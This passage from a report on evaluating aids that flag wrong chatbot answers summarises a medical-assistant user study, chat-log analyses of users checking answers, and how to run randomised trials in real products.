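In both stages, people judge answers to questions that someone else wrote. Real users write their own questions, and a good model can give a poor answer to an incomplete one. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested how much this matters. They gave 1,298 adults in the UK descriptions of medical situations, at most two each from a set of ten. Participants had to name the conditions that might be responsible and choose a level of care, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. The rest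 used whatever they normally would, mostly search engines and trusted health websites.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, given the full description | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |
| AI-simulated patients using the models | 60.7% | 57.3% |

People who did not use the models chose the right level of care about as often as people who did, but had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition.

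Useful information disappeared at two points. The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of the conversations, partly because users left out symptoms. The user's first message was incomplete in 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely. People then often failed to pick out the right suggestion. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34% of these were correct. People's final answers were little better, with 39% of the listed conditions correct, so people had hardly separated the correct suggestions from the incorrect ones.

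Models' scores on medical exam questions about the same conditions did not predict these results. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the exam questions while fewer than 20% of its users succeeded. Simulated patients could not replace people either, because they named relevant conditions most often in different situations than people did.

The comparison may exaggerate the gap. An answer counted as correct if it included any relevant condition, and people listed only 1.33 conditions on average, so a model that listed more had a better chance of being marked correct. The models date from 2024. Newer ones would probably do better alone, but Bean and colleagues consider it unclear whether people using them would too.

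The experiment did not include a detection aid. An aid might have helped people choose among the model's suggestions, but it could also have misled them. When a user gives an incomplete description, the model's answer can fit that description and still be wrong for the patient, and a detector that sees only the conversation might rate the answer as reliable. At least one part of a trial should therefore let participants write their own questions.

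### What chat logs can show

Logs of real chats contain many of people's own questions. Biswas and Lin studied 489,283 exchanges from two public collections, each consisting of a chatbot's answer and the user's reply in the next message. A language model classified a reply as "checking" if it asked for evidence or confirmation (such as "Are you sure?"), "challenging" if it disputed the answer, and "accepting" if the user carried on without doing either. Of the 368,644 replies to a checkable answer, 28.7% checked or challenged it.

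The ratio of checking to accepting was 1.10 times as high after answers with uncertain wording as after other answers (95% confidence interval 1.07 to 1.14). For example, if 20 users checked a plain answer for every 100 who accepted it, about 22 would check an uncertain answer for every 100 who accepted it. The ratio of challenging to accepting was 1.04 times as high. The researchers adjusted for topic, answer length, model and position in the conversation.

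This is an association, so the wording may not have caused the extra checking. A chatbot may hedge more on hard or disputed questions, and users may check those answers more whatever the wording. Adjusting for topic can't remove this difference, because the seven categories are broad and each includes both easy and hard questions. In technical help, users checked answers with uncertain wording more often but challenged them less, which could be due to the kind of problem as much as the wording.

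The logs also lack most of the information needed to evaluate a detection aid. They don't record whether an answer was right, so researchers can't calculate separate acceptance rates for right and wrong answers. They also don't record clicks on sources or searches elsewhere, so a user who reads a hedge, looks up the answer and then asks her next question is counted as accepting the answer. The data include only answers that got a reply, so they leave out users who stop trusting the chatbot and leave.

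The sample and the labels add further uncertainty. The sample includes only conversations that people chose to share. One person reviewed 200 replies the model had labelled as checking and 200 it had labelled as challenging, and agreed with 89% and 92% of the labels respectively. Nobody measured how many such replies the model had missed.

### Randomised trials in real products

A company can combine the realism of logs with the controls of an experiment by randomly giving an aid to some of its users. It should randomize by user rather than by answer, because people learn over time how much to trust a warning. The trial should last for weeks, so that the novelty wears off and users see enough false alarms that they might start ignoring warnings. Comparing the first week with the last shows whether they do.

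Real users also have their own reasons to care whether an answer is right. Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025) surveyed 192 mostly German and Swiss adults for *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, and 11% described adjusting their trust to what was at stake. One respondent trusted a chatbot fully "if it's ok to be wrong", but only 70–80% when the answer had to be correct. These are self-reports, and a trial could show whether warnings change behaviour more when an error would be serious.

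Finding the errors is harder than recruiting enough users. Suppose 2% of answers are wrong and each user gets 120 answers in six weeks, or 2.4 wrong answers on average. With the same assumptions as before, about 205 users per group would be enough to detect a fall in acceptance of wrong answers from 50% to 40%. But to find all the errors, experts would have to grade nearly 25,000 answers per group. They could reduce the work by grading most of the flagged answers and a random sample of the rest, then weighting the results. The company should also run the detector on the no-aid group's answers without showing the flags, so that it can compare similar answers in both groups.

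Acceptance is also harder to observe in real use than in a laboratory, because a user who says nothing more may have believed the answer, doubted it or lost interest. The company can ask a random sample of users the next day whether they used the answer and checked it.

A long trial can also show whether people lose the habit of judging answers for themselves. In a numerical model by Gan and Gan, an organisation with a very good automated checker detects 99.3% of errors while the checker works, but only 21.5% when it first fails, because the staff have stopped practising. With a weaker checker, the figures are 86.8% and 75.0%. They also cite a study of colonoscopy, in which doctors look for growths in the bowel. After hospitals introduced AI assistance, doctors working without it found growths in 22.4% of procedures, down from 28.4%. That study was observational, so changes in the patients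 or in doctors' effort may explain part of the fall. A company could test for the same effect by switching the aid off for a random half of its users in the last week of its trial, then comparing the share of wrong answers they accept with the share accepted by people who never had the aid.
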